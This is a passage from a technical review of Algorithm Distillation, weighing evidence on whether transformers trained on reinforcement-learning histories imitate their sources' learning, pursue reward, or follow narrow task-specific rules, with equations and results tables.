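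Thinning also changes what follows a success. In a complete history, the episode after the first success comes from a policy that A3C has barely adjusted. In a thinned history, the next episode took place ten episodes later, by which time the source may have succeeded several more times and adjusted its policy after each. The loss then trains the model to change its behaviour more after one visible success, so the model learns faster without valuing the reward.

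Thinning the record can speed up learning by removing the delay that comes from small weight updates, but it can't remove the time needed to search. The student cannot use anything the source discovered in the deleted episodes, so it has to find the key and the door through its own play. Beaussant and Mounsif kept one episode in four, eight or ten, depending on the robot. They describe a trade-off in which too sparse a record makes the student's learning unstable, while too dense a record takes more compute to train on and may increase the number of episodes the student needs to learn.

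The experiment shows that a student can be faster than its source, but it does not cleanly test the imitation view, because a reward-seeking student would also have outpaced a slow source. Laskin and colleagues compared the student with A3C, not with a second student trained on all 2,000 episodes, and they report only one thinning factor. The evidence would be stronger if the student's speed rose and fell with the thinning factor.

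### Improvement in data where nothing learns

If the model only needs to see improvement, the histories need not come from a learner. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, tested this with a method they call AD^ε. They generated histories from a fixed policy, the demonstrator, which took a random action with probability ε at each step. They started ε at 1, lowered it slightly after every action until it reached 0, and collected the last 10% of the data without noise. The resulting histories look like learning, but the demonstrator's policy never changes, and no reward affects a later action.

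In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues used a demonstrator program that knew the goal's location and walked there. In Watermaze, the demonstrator was an agent they had trained with PPO. They trained the transformer on 65 goals in Dark Room, 1,000 in Key-to-Door and 1,056 in Watermaze. Its context held 80, 160 and 250 steps in those environments, or four or five full-length episodes. They tested it on goals outside the training set, 16 in Dark Room and 200 in each of the other two, and averaged the results over three training runs.

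The student improved with practice in all three environments. In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, it did about as well as a model trained on real learning histories and much better than one trained only on expert play. Zisman and colleagues also found that starting the noise at 0.5 instead of 1 made no difference, so the histories do not have to begin with a complete novice.

These results rule out one account of AD, that the model must recover a reinforcement-learning algorithm's update rule from its effects, because the noise schedule contains no such rule. They also show that a record that only looks like learning can be enough for AD.

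They do not show that the student ignores reward. An AD^ε demonstrator is given the goal's location from the start, whereas the student has to find it. To predict the demonstrator's next step, the student needs to estimate both the noise level and the goal, and a reward in the context is the best evidence of where the goal is. A rule such as "return to where the reward came" would also predict well, because the demonstrator always heads there.

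A demonstrator that knows the task could also cause the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own guesses as expert knowledge. The noise weakens this effect. When the noise level ε is 0.5, a given step is six times as likely when it is the best step towards the goal as when it is not. At 0.9 the ratio is about 1.6, and at 1 the step gives no information about the goal. Random-looking play in the context suggests a high ε, so the model's early wandering should give it little evidence about the goal.

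### The pace test

Zisman and colleagues varied how quickly the noise faded. In Key-to-Door, they used a demonstrator whose best play earned half the optimal return, and spread the noise schedule over 200, 2,000, 4,000 or 10,000 episodes per goal. They kept the numbers of goals and data samples fixed. The student beat its demonstrator by the widest margin with 2,000 episodes. The margin was smaller with 4,000 and 10,000 episodes, and also with 200, though the student still learned.

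They suggest that a fast schedule leaves too little exploration in the data, because play soon settles at the demonstrator's final level. They argue that a slow schedule makes the improvement too slight for the model to pick up, especially when the context is short.

The second explanation is incomplete because the improvement within a single context is too small to detect. On the 2,000-episode schedule, ε fell by 0.000007 per step, or about 0.001 over the 160 steps of a full context. Chance alone makes the share of random actions in 160 steps vary by several percentage points. Even at the best pace, then, a model could only have learned that slightly better play tends to come next by training on thousands of excerpts.

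A student that copied the pace of its data exactly would not have time to finish improving on the slow schedules. Each Key-to-Door test run lasted 1,000 episodes, a tenth of the longest schedule and half of the 2,000-episode one. This would explain why slower schedules gave worse results. It would not explain the weaker result with the 200-episode schedule, because that student should have finished improving early in the run. The comparison also uses the student's final return, whereas the imitation view predicts how quickly the return rises.

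Dark Room provides a more direct check. Zisman and colleagues list 25,000 episodes per goal in the training data, but at test time the student passed the best play of a half-random demonstrator within its 250 episodes. Their pseudocode gives a faster schedule, in which the noise level ε falls by 1/25,000 after each action. Even then, ε would take 12,500 steps, or 625 episodes, to fall from 1 to 0.5, where this demonstrator stopped.

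So this student did not replay the training curve at its original speed. The result is still consistent with a looser version of the imitation view, in which the model infers the goal and the noise level from recent play and acts accordingly. Such a model can skip stages, especially if the experimenter always takes its most likely action. If Zisman and colleagues sampled the actions instead, the speed is harder to explain.

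### Students that beat their demonstrators

The student's final scores are the strongest objection to the imitation view in these experiments. In one set of tests, Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering ε well before it reached 0, so even the best play in the training data was poor, but the student did far better. The table shows the demonstrator's final noise level, the action probabilities this implies, and the average return per episode for demonstrator and student. The probabilities assume that the demonstrator has one preferred action in each situation.

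| Environment | Final noise ε | Preferred action | Each other action | Demonstrator's return | Student's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

An exact copy of the demonstrator would earn the same reward, so a student that earns about twice as much seems to be pursuing reward itself.

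The defence is that imitation can average away noise. In every row of the table, the preferred action is still by far the most likely, so an imitator that always takes its most likely action will copy the demonstrator's good actions and none of its random ones.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves both halves of this argument for a simple setting in which a model gives one answer to each input. If the model matches the average of its experts exactly and samples from its own probabilities, it cannot outscore the best of them. But if it learned from a single expert whose only errors are uniformly random, it beats that expert at a low enough temperature. The half-random demonstrator in Dark Room is an expert of this kind once the student has located the goal.

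The strength of the objection therefore depends on how Zisman and colleagues chose actions from the student's probabilities, which their paper does not give. Their code page, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2024), confirms the noise level for Watermaze but does not include the rule for choosing actions either. Laskin and colleagues, whose method they adapted, sampled from the model's predictions.

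How to interpret the student's Dark Room score of 14.08 depends on whether it sampled its actions or always took the most likely one. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stays there earns about 16.5 per episode, averaged over all 81 goals. A perfect imitator that had found the goal would earn close to that if it always took the most likely action, so 14.08 would suggest a good but imperfect imitator. If the student sampled its actions, the score would be much harder to reconcile with imitation. On a rough calculation that ignores the walls, an agent has to take the right step about 90% of the time to earn 14 per episode, but the demonstrator never did so more than 60% of the time. A student that sampled would have had to give a probability of about 0.9 to actions that had at most 0.6 in the training data, which the imitation loss penalises.

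In Key-to-Door and Watermaze, Zisman and colleagues used a separate set of tasks to choose the best version of the model, which could have contributed to the scores. If they judged the versions by return, reward had some influence on the result through that choice. In Dark Room they took the last version, so selection cannot explain the gain there, which was the largest.

Students trained on weaker demonstrators performed worse. In Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues compared demonstrators at 50%, 30% and 15% of the optimal return. At 30%, the demonstrator earned 0.6 per episode and rarely reached the door. The student still outperformed it but struggled with the door. At 15%, the student learned to fetch the key but not to find the door. They suspect that the data contained too few examples of the door opening.

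Averaging can explain this pattern. With unlimited data, it would identify the preferred action of even a very noisy demonstrator, but as ε approaches 1, that action becomes barely more common than the rest, and the difference may not be detectable in a finite dataset. But a model learning to pursue reward would also need examples of the door leading to reward, so the decline doesn't favour either view.

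### Surpassing the source in other domains

Experiments outside reinforcement learning confirm that imitators can outperform everyone they imitate. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human chess games, limiting each training set to players below a certain rating. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game. When sampled at a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At the original temperature, they did not surpass the players they were trained on.

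*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence on decoding in a test of factual knowledge. The researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional entities, simulated experts who each got some of them wrong, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. The experts' mistakes were independent, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

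Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can surpass experts without sharpening the probabilities. If experts write more about what they know best, a model that reproduces the overall mixture relies on each expert mainly where that expert is strong. AD surpasses its sources in this sense almost by design, since each A3C agent learned a single task and would do badly on most others, while one AD model handles them all. This cannot explain the AD^ε scores, because there the student outscored even the best stage it could have selected from the data, although the demonstrators' policies already encoded the goal.

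A model can also infer which behaviour to imitate. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) trained a policy jointly with estimates of how skilled each demonstrator was in each situation, without skill labels. The policy learned from the good behaviour, filtered out the bad, and could outperform the best demonstrator. Stage inference in AD^ε is a related estimate, but the ordinary imitation loss trains the model to reproduce the noise it infers, whereas Beliaev and colleagues' method is designed to remove such noise.

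More recently, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied learned parts of reinforcement-learning algorithms, such as a network that replaces the usual rule for updating weights. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, they trained a second network, the student, to reproduce the first one's outputs and found that this sometimes improved performance. However, they regularly measured how well each student worked in reinforcement learning and kept the version that performed best, so the students they reported depended on return as well as imitation.

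The averaging defence works only when errors vary. If a demonstrator takes the same wrong turn every time it reaches a certain cell, the wrong turn is its most likely action, and an imitator will copy it at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that their third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, and they attribute this to less diverse data. A student that reliably corrected a consistent error would be much better evidence for the reward view than one that avoided random slips.

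Zisman and colleagues came closest to such a test when they replaced the noisy expert with a suboptimal policy. They trained an imitator on play that noise had reduced to half the optimal return, then used it to generate a new set of histories. A model trained on these histories did as well as the one trained on the original histories. But the imitator had learned its mistakes from random noise, so they were probably still scattered across the actions, and averaging could remove them again.

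## The view that the model works towards reward

The reward view explains a model's improvement by which actions earn reward, rather than by what tends to come later in a learning history. The best argument for it starts from the same training loss as the imitation view. Laskin and colleagues conclude that training leaves the model with a "policy improvement operator", because it must infer the source algorithm's next, better policy to predict accurately. A supporter of the reward view would add that no model could improve a policy in a new task without finding out which actions lead to reward there.

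### What a policy improvement operator does

In reinforcement-learning theory, a policy improvement operator takes in a policy and puts out another that earns at least as much. The textbook version uses the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The new policy takes the action with the highest value in every state:

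$$\pi'(s) = \arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Reward is part of this definition, because $Q^\pi$ is a sum of expected rewards.

The operator that Laskin and colleagues attribute to AD has less to work with. It takes in a record of several episodes and the current observation, and outputs probabilities for the next action. Over a whole episode, those probabilities amount to a policy, which should be slightly better than the one that produced the record. The recorded movements show roughly what the old policy was, but in a Dark Room task with a new goal, only the rewards can show which change would improve it.

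Laskin and colleagues also point out that their model's total reward per episode rises, even though the model receives only the reward for each step and never the total. They take this as a sign that it has learned credit assignment. In the harder Dark Room, where an episode contains at most one reward, the model still uses successes from earlier episodes to find the goal again. The researchers describe the maximisation of return as emerging from modelling the histories.

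The weak point of this view is the assumption that a model trained to produce later policies is learning to produce better ones. The loss trains the model to output the source's next policy, which is an improvement only because the source was improving. On histories of steady progress, an operator that improves policies has the same loss as one that makes them resemble a later stage of the source.

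Predicting change also barely lowers the model's loss when the source learns slowly. Suppose the source takes the best step with probability 0.5 throughout the context and 0.501 in the next episode. A model that copied the old policy exactly would exceed the lowest possible loss by about 0.000002 nats per step, compared with an entropy of 0.69 nats for a choice between two actions.

But the model does not know the old policy exactly and has to estimate it from a few dozen steps. A reward helps a great deal with this, because it indicates where the source is likely to head even from cells the source has not visited in the context. The pressure to use rewards may therefore come mostly from the need to identify the current policy, and only slightly from the need to predict its improvement.

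### A bandit with the rewards reversed

Laskin and colleagues tested whether the model responds to reward with a bandit that had 10 arms and allowed 100 pulls. The source was Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), an algorithm that scores each arm by its average payout plus a bonus for uncertainty, then pulls the arm with the highest score. In a common version, the score of arm $a$ after $t$ pulls is

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

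where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average payout and $n_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has pulled it. Suppose that after 50 pulls one arm has paid 18 times out of 30 and another once out of 3. Their scores are about 1.11 and 1.95, so UCB goes back to the second arm, which has the worse record but has had only three trials.

The reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. Laskin and colleagues found that AD learned reliably on tasks like those in training, as did RL², the agent trained directly for reward. The model trained only on expert play did better than chance but could not learn these tasks reliably. When the reward moved to the even arms, AD did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and the expert-trained model failed.

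This result rules out some simple explanations of AD. A model that had memorised which arms tend to give rewards would have kept pulling odd arms, and so would a model that followed a fixed timetable, such as sampling for 30 pulls and then settling on an odd arm. AD's choices must have depended on the rewards in its context.

AD's results on this test need not have depended on a goal of getting payouts, because a faithful imitator of UCB would also pass. UCB ignores an arm's number when scoring it, so it does equally well with odd and even arms. If the context holds every pull so far, the prediction that minimises the imitation loss is UCB's own choice, however often each arm paid in training. The test shows that AD copied UCB's sensitivity to reward along with the rest of its behaviour.

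RL²'s failure even counts slightly against the reward view. If each training task had one best arm, each odd arm had a 19% chance of being it and each even arm a 1% chance. An agent that maximised reward over those tasks should have learned to try the odd arms first. RL² apparently learned a bias of this kind, while AD behaved more like UCB, which has none. The comparison is imperfect, since an ideal reward-maximiser would have switched to the even arms once the odd ones had yielded little reward, so RL² must also have learned its task imperfectly. The reversed case was also not wholly new to AD, since about one training case in twenty had the reward under an even arm.

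### What expert data leaves out

Expert Distillation, the control model that Laskin and colleagues trained only on expert play, also received rewards as input. It differed from AD only in its training data.

In both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, the control's return stayed flat or fell over the run, while in Key-to-Door it rose slightly. Laskin and colleagues explain that the control was trained only on experts going straight to their goals, but in a new task it first had to search. Key-to-Door was a partial exception because each episode begins in a random place, so the agent sometimes started beside the key and discovered its location.

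The control's failure shows that including rewards in the input is not enough to make a model use them well, perhaps because rewards add little information to expert histories. An expert takes a direct route to the goal in every episode, so a model can predict the next route by copying the last one. Early in a learning history, the source moves almost aimlessly, and an occasional reward is much more useful for predicting what it will do later. A model trained on learning histories can therefore improve its predictions by using reward. Both the reward view and the imitation view depend on this, since an imitator also has to work out where its source would go.

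Laskin and colleagues' test, which filled the context with a source's play, supports the same explanation. AD improved every policy it was given, while the control improved them slightly at most. When a half-trained source had already found the goal, the control had the information in its context to go straight there, but it kept playing at about the source's level.

AD's success here looks like genuine policy improvement, because the model was given another agent's policy and made it better. But it improved faster when it started from a better policy, which fits the imitation view more closely. A competent reward-seeker should need only one success in its prompt, so the quality of the other episodes should hardly matter. However, poor prompts are also more likely to contain no success at all, and then a reward-seeker would also have to search. Distinguishing the two views would require comparing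 good and poor prompts that all contain a reward.

### Replacing the imitation loss with Q-learning

Another kind of evidence comes from researchers who changed the loss to measure reward. This change should make little difference if AD already produced a reward-maximiser.

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, kept AD's transformer and its recorded histories but trained the network to estimate action values. The simplest of their losses, from the algorithm DQN, is

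$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \Big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a')\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are a recorded state and action, $r$ is the reward that followed and $s'$ is the next state. $Q_{\theta'}$ is a slowly updated copy of the network's estimates. The loss is small when the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. At test time, the model takes the action with the highest value.

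This loss uses the recorded action only to select which estimate to correct, and doesn't penalize the model for ranking a different action higher. In the earlier two-armed slot-machine example, the ideal AD model chooses arm A with probability 0.9 because the source did. A model trained to estimate the next payout would learn values of 5/7 for A and 2/7 for B, and choose A every time.

A network that learns from fixed records may overestimate the value of an action that the records rarely contain, and no new experience corrects the error. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) therefore adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for actions other than the recorded ones. Tarasov and colleagues describe their version of CQL as a mixture of DQN and AD, because the penalty resembles an imitation loss. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) limits overestimation by estimating how good the better recorded actions are,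 without taking a maximum over all possible actions.

For the grid tasks, they collected histories from a simple Q-learning source algorithm in two sizes each of Dark Room and Key-to-Door. They ran each trained model for 100 episodes on new tasks and divided the area under its learning curve by the area for an expert. They also tried XLand-MiniGrid, a grid environment whose rules vary from task to task, using 1% of an existing dataset.

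| Training loss | Average gain over AD on new grid tasks | Score on XLand-MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (AD) | – | 0.22 |
| DQN | 16.6% | 0.42 |
| CQL | 28.8% | 0.40 |
| IQL | 23.7% | 0.46 |

The benefit depended on the quality of the data. Tarasov and colleagues split the histories into early, middle and late thirds and trained separate models on each. When the models were trained on early thirds, AD never scored above 0.4 on a grid task, while DQN did best. In the smaller Key-to-Door environment, with early histories from 1,000 tasks, DQN scored 0.63, CQL 0.58 and IQL 0.50. When the models were trained on late thirds that covered many tasks, AD was competitive with the best methods, and DQN did much worse than CQL and IQL.

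A loss that measures reward did not always help. With early Key-to-Door histories from only 250 tasks, CQL and IQL scored about 0.15. AD also did slightly better than them in the small Dark Room with 20 or 40 training goals and one history per goal. In simulated robot tasks, TD3, a reward-maximising method with no safeguards for learning from fixed records, did worse than AD. But a version of TD3 with an added imitation term outperformed AD on most datasets.

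### How much of the gain comes from the loss

The value-based models had an advantage besides their loss. Tarasov and colleagues also gave them the current step number and a marker for the end of each episode, which AD did not receive. They tested the effect of these inputs on nine Key-to-Door datasets. The inputs raised the mean score from 0.42 to 0.57 for DQN, from 0.56 to 0.60 for CQL, and from 0.52 to 0.58 for IQL. (The averages printed in the paper are lower, apparently because the sum of nine scores was divided by twelve.)

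These are improvements of about 35%, 7% and 12%. For DQN, the extra inputs could account for the whole 16.6% advantage over AD. CQL's 28.8% advantage is about four times what the inputs added, so most of it probably comes from the loss, although the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

The decoding rule may matter too. The value-based models always take their highest-scoring action, so if AD sampled its actions, some of its deficit came from the sampling. However, AD had a better chance of being well tuned, because Tarasov and colleagues tried 54 settings for it on the grid tasks but only 9 for CQL and 18 for IQL, and did not tune DQN separately.

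They also tried a simpler way to push AD towards higher returns. They added the return still to come in each episode as an input and set it to the highest possible value at test time. This made almost no difference. In Key-to-Door with 1,000 training tasks, the score went from 0.77 to 0.75. They suggest that asking for a high return from the start discouraged the exploration that a new task requires.

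### Imitating the better actions more strongly

A gentler change keeps the imitation loss but gives more weight to actions that turned out well. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, call their version the Decision Importance Transformer. They first train two transformers to estimate an action's advantage, $A(s,a)$, which is how much more return it brings than the recorded policy earns on average from that state. They then train the acting model with the loss

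$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, D)\right]$$

where $D$ is the context and $\eta$ controls how strongly the advantage counts. With $\eta$ very large, all the weights approach 1 and the loss becomes ordinary imitation.

Dong and colleagues show that the loss trains the model towards the policy with the highest advantage after subtracting $\eta$ times its KL divergence from the recorded policy. The method therefore falls between copying the source and maximising reward, and a smaller $\eta$ moves it closer to maximising reward. In the two-armed example, the source picks arm A 90% of the time, and the advantages relative to its average payout are 0.04 for A and −0.39 for B. The ideal model picks A with probability 0.93 if $\eta$ is 1, the value they used in all their experiments, and 0.998 if $\eta$ is 0.1.

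The Dark Room data came from a policy that mixed optimal and random actions and earned less than 30% of the optimal return. The models were trained on 80 goals and tested on 20 new ones. Over 40 episodes, the weighted model began below AD and DPT (the transformer that learns from optimal action labels) and then overtook both. The same model without the weights did poorly. In two simulated robot tasks, the weighted model again outperformed its unweighted version and AD.

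The comparison with the unweighted version is more informative than the comparison with AD, because AD learned from different data, the complete histories of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The weighted and unweighted models used the same network and the same records, and both received rewards in their contexts. Only the model whose loss favoured rewarding actions learned to explore new Dark Room tasks effectively. But the unweighted model is not quite AD, since its Dark Room data contained no improvement. Its failure shows that imitation does not produce a pursuit of reward from every kind of data, but it is weaker evidence about what imitating a learner produces.

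In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine value estimates with weighted imitation in one transformer, which outputs a policy, the value of each action and the value of the current state. They train the state value with an asymmetric loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 1, an ordinary average gives the state a value of 0.5. With the asymmetry parameter set to 0.9, the estimate is 0.9, close to the value of the better action.

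These value estimates let a model combine parts of different records, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one recorded agent reached the key but never the door, while another wandered from the key's position to the door. Q-learning, unlike imitation, can pass the value of the door back along the second route to the key and then along the first, even though no agent completed the whole journey efficiently. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains over other methods, especially with suboptimal data. But their model also uses a separately trained network to compress the context into a task description, so the gains can't be attributed to the reward-based losses alone.

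### A value estimate that may mark the stage of learning

Adding a value estimate does not always make reward the objective. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to predict the source's actions and the expected return alongside each one. At test time, the model's prediction of that return goes back into its context at every step. The loss is the imitation loss plus the squared error of the predicted value, so it does not train the model to seek higher return.

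Zhang and colleagues motivate the method with an account of AD that is close to the reward view. They treat the network's internal summary of its context, $\phi$, as if it were a set of weights that a reinforcement-learning algorithm was adjusting after each action:

$$\Delta\phi \;\propto\; G\,\nabla_{\phi}\log\pi(a \mid s,\phi)$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the change in the summary and $G$ is the return that followed the action. Actions followed by a high return become more likely. This is a working interpretation, not a proven description of the network. It predicts that learning will be erratic when the model has only a few noisy returns to learn from.

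They did find that AD was erratic. In Dark Room, an occasional bad episode was often followed by several more, and AD recovered slowly. They attribute this to noise in the returns, but stage inference could also explain it. A bad episode makes the context look like the record of a less advanced source, so an imitator plays worse, which makes the next context look worse too. A capable reward-seeker should be less vulnerable if an earlier success is still in the context, because a bad episode does not change where the goal is.

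The added value estimate reduced the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested six types of task in Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with walls, doors and lava, using 20 new tasks of each type. The average return was higher than AD's on all six, but the gains were small. The largest was from 0.911 to 0.955, on a task where the agent must clear a blocked door and pick up an object. Drops in return of at least 5% from one episode to the next became less frequent on five of the six types. On a door-unlocking task, their frequency fell from 4.9% to 0.2%.

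The training target for the value estimate favours the explanation by stage. The target was the average return of the source's policy at that point in its training, so it was the same for every state the policy visited and in effect labelled how far the source had advanced. Several such labels in the context give a model a record of its stage that one bad episode cannot overturn. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the label with a value specific to each state, which is closer to what a reward-maximiser would use, results improved on two task types and worsened on four.

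The model relied on the content of these expected-return estimates. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with zeros or froze them during a run, the return fell on both task types where they tried this. The estimates therefore influenced the model's actions, but an imitator could also use them to select which stage of its source to copy.

### What a gain over imitation implies

If an AD model already maximised reward, training it with a loss that measures reward should have improved it little, unless the model lacked the ability or the data to do better. The experiments by Tarasov and colleagues make both exceptions less plausible. Their value-based models used the same kind of transformer and learned from the same histories, so the network was capable of better play and the histories contained the information it needed. On early histories, AD did not use that information to play well.

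The results on XLand-MiniGrid are more compatible with the data explanation. Tarasov and colleagues note that AD had reached about 0.4 in earlier work with 100 times as much data and 500 test episodes instead of 150, so AD can come close to the value-based scores with enough data and episodes. A model could respond to reward in the right way and still need many examples to do it well.

The pattern across early and late histories is harder for the reward view to explain than the average gain. An imitator should do badly when its source was poor and well when its source was nearly optimal, and this is what happened. Poor data might also make a reward-seeker less skilled, but DQN did comparatively well on the same data. In the experiments by Zisman and colleagues, students surpassed noisy demonstrators, but this is not a clear counterexample because each demonstrator consistently preferred good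 actions despite the noise. A source in the first third of its learning has often not yet formed such a preference, so averaging its choices recovers little.

Work on safety constraints points the same way. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied AD models that have to earn reward while keeping a separate cost, such as contact with hazards, within a budget. They write that such a model "can only learn the behavior its histories show". To reduce its costs, they left its weights alone and adjusted its action probabilities at test time:

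$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid c) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\hat c(a)\big)$$

where $c$ is the context and $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted immediate cost of an action. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. This lowered the average cost in all five environments, but it also lowered the final return in four. The model had received the costs and the remaining budget as inputs all along, yet an outside correction could still make it more cautious.

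These comparisons count against the strong claim that AD produces a reward maximiser. The reward view, as defined at the start, is only that the model selects actions because its context indicates that they lead to reward. A model could do this while choosing among the kinds of behaviour its sources displayed, and training it with a loss that rewarded going beyond them would still improve it.

In this weaker form, the reward view is compatible with much of the imitation view. A network trained to imitate UCB could predict its next pull by computing UCB's scores, and it would then be selecting actions by comparing the rewards each arm had given. A network that had learned only to return to wherever a reward last appeared would not be selecting actions by reward in this sense, although it would get nearly as much reward in Dark Room.

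## The view that no general learning algorithm is inside

Sceptics doubt that an AD model has learned either a source's way of learning or a general way of choosing actions by their reward. Sam Marks, whose LessWrong post proposed the narrow-rule view, argued in 2022 that the test tasks are too similar and too easy to require a learning algorithm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a network with frozen weights could not run a substantial learning algorithm even if its tasks required one.

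### A rule that is enough for Dark Room

Marks suspected that the models had learned roughly this rule: if the context contains an episode that ended in reward, go to where that episode ended; otherwise, move more or less at random.

The goal in the earlier example is three cells up and two to the right of the centre. Ignoring the walls, an agent that acts at random will reach that cell in roughly 7% of 20-step episodes, so it will need about 14 episodes to find the goal. In the basic Dark Room, an episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, and a wandering agent may be somewhere else by the end. The rule therefore works better if it stores the cell where the reward arrived. In the next episode, the agent reaches that cell in five steps and stays there, earning 16 rewards, the maximum for this goal.

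This agent doesn't estimate the value of any action, plan a route or weigh exploration against exploitation. It succeeds because the goal never moves between episodes and the agent always observes its own coordinates.

The rule also fits the finding that AD needs a context of two to four episodes. Suppose an agent with an earlier success in its context returns to the goal in 80% of episodes, while an agent without one finds it in 7%. With a one-episode context, a single miss removes the goal's location from the context, and in the long run the agent succeeds in about 26% of episodes. With a four-episode context, the agent loses the location only after four misses in a row, and it succeeds in about 79%.

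Marks expected the real models to have learned a few refinements to the bare rule. A model might search a different part of the room after a failed episode, or act less competently when its context looks like a beginner's record. The second refinement is stage inference, so his account overlaps with the imitation view. The imitation loss would favour some such refinement because a source usually does not go straight back to the goal after its first success. The bare rule would therefore predict these early episodes badly, although it would predict later ones well.

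He explained the failure of models trained only on expert play in the same way. Every episode in expert data ends in reward, so a model gets no examples of what should follow an unrewarded episode and no training to act differently after one. He guessed that such a model picks a goal position from its training data and keeps returning there, however often it finds no reward. He thought that AD does explore, but only by copying an incompetent learner when it has no better information.

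One reply to Marks is that AD also learned in settings where his rule makes no sense as stated. Slot machines have no places to walk to, and Watermaze gives the agent camera images instead of coordinates. But the models for these environments were trained separately, so each needed only a rule for its own environment. For the slot machines, the rule could be to repeat any arm that has given a reward and otherwise try another. In Watermaze, the model has to recognise places by the patterns on the walls, so the rule is harder to carry out but just as narrow.

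Marks also said he would have changed his mind if a model trained on Dark Room could learn from its context to collect keys and unlock boxes. He would have taken that as strong evidence of a reasonably general reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the model.

### How many tasks the model needs

Laskin and colleagues trained models on different numbers of Key-to-Door tasks. Their results bear on this argument because they show when a model stops depending on the particular tasks it was trained on. They tested every model on the same set of tasks for 300 episodes. The table compares their results with how much of each test task had probably appeared in training. The last two columns are estimates that assume the training tasks were a random sample.

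| Training tasks | Share of all 6,561 tasks | Learning on test tasks | Cells that had held a key in training | Test tasks with both key cell and door cell familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | none | 1 | about 0% |
| 9 | 0.1% | none | 9 | 1% |
| 18 | 0.3% | none | 16 | 4% |
| 37 | 0.6% | some | 30 | 14% |
| 75 | 1.1% | some | 49 | 37% |
| 151 | 2.3% | some | 69 | 72% |
| 1,212 | 18% | among the best | 81 | 100% |
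| 2,424 | 37% | among the best | 81 | 100% |

With only 18 tasks, a model can lower its loss by memorising all 18 solutions and using the context to work out which one applies. On a new task, none of the memorised solutions is right. This would explain the complete lack of learning in the first three rows, even though training hid a random 30% or so of the input to limit overfitting.

With 1,212 tasks, memorising whole tasks is much harder, but each of the 81 cells has held the key in about 15 training tasks and the door in about 15 others. A model can then do well by learning how to get to any cell, then going first to the cell that gave the first reward and next to the one that gave the second. The successful models must have been able to combine a familiar key position with a familiar door position in a new way. This takes more than memory, but Marks's rule, extended to two rewards, would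 also do it.

The row for 151 tasks complicates this explanation. For nearly three-quarters of the test tasks, the model had probably seen both cells in their roles during training, yet it performed poorly overall. Perhaps it needed to see each cell more than once or twice before it could reliably reach it. It may also have had less data, since Laskin and colleagues do not report whether they kept the number of histories the same when they reduced the number of tasks.

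The experiment is therefore evidence against the simplest sceptical explanation, that the model stores complete solutions. It doesn't show whether a model can learn a task with different rules, because every test task was still a search for a key and a door in the same empty room.

### Whether later tasks are more varied

Researchers have since tried AD on harder problems, but most have kept the narrow definition of a new task. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues tested their recurrent version of AD on slot machines, the two grid tasks, and Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm's movements are continuous, and its observations are much richer than a pair of coordinates. For each type of task, such as pushing an object or reaching for a point, they used 50 training tasks and 50 test tasks that differed only in where the object and goal were. Their model generally matched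 or beat ordinary AD.

These results show that AD can handle more complicated movement and perception. They do not meet Marks's condition, because a model that had learned to push never had to learn another kind of task from its context. The slot machines likewise differed only in each arm's average payout.

Two results mentioned earlier come from more varied tasks. AD learned to some extent in XLand-MiniGrid, where the rules change from task to task. A single rule about returning to a rewarded place is unlikely to be enough there, so the model had probably learned something broader. But the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. The Vintix model was trained on 87 tasks but could not yet handle substantially new ones.

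The evidence so far fits a model that generalises across whatever varied in training, but not much further. On this reading, how narrow or general a model is becomes a matter of degree. Training on more varied tasks would make shortcuts less useful, and with enough variety, the simplest strategy that works on all of them might be a learning algorithm.

### What a frozen network would have to reproduce

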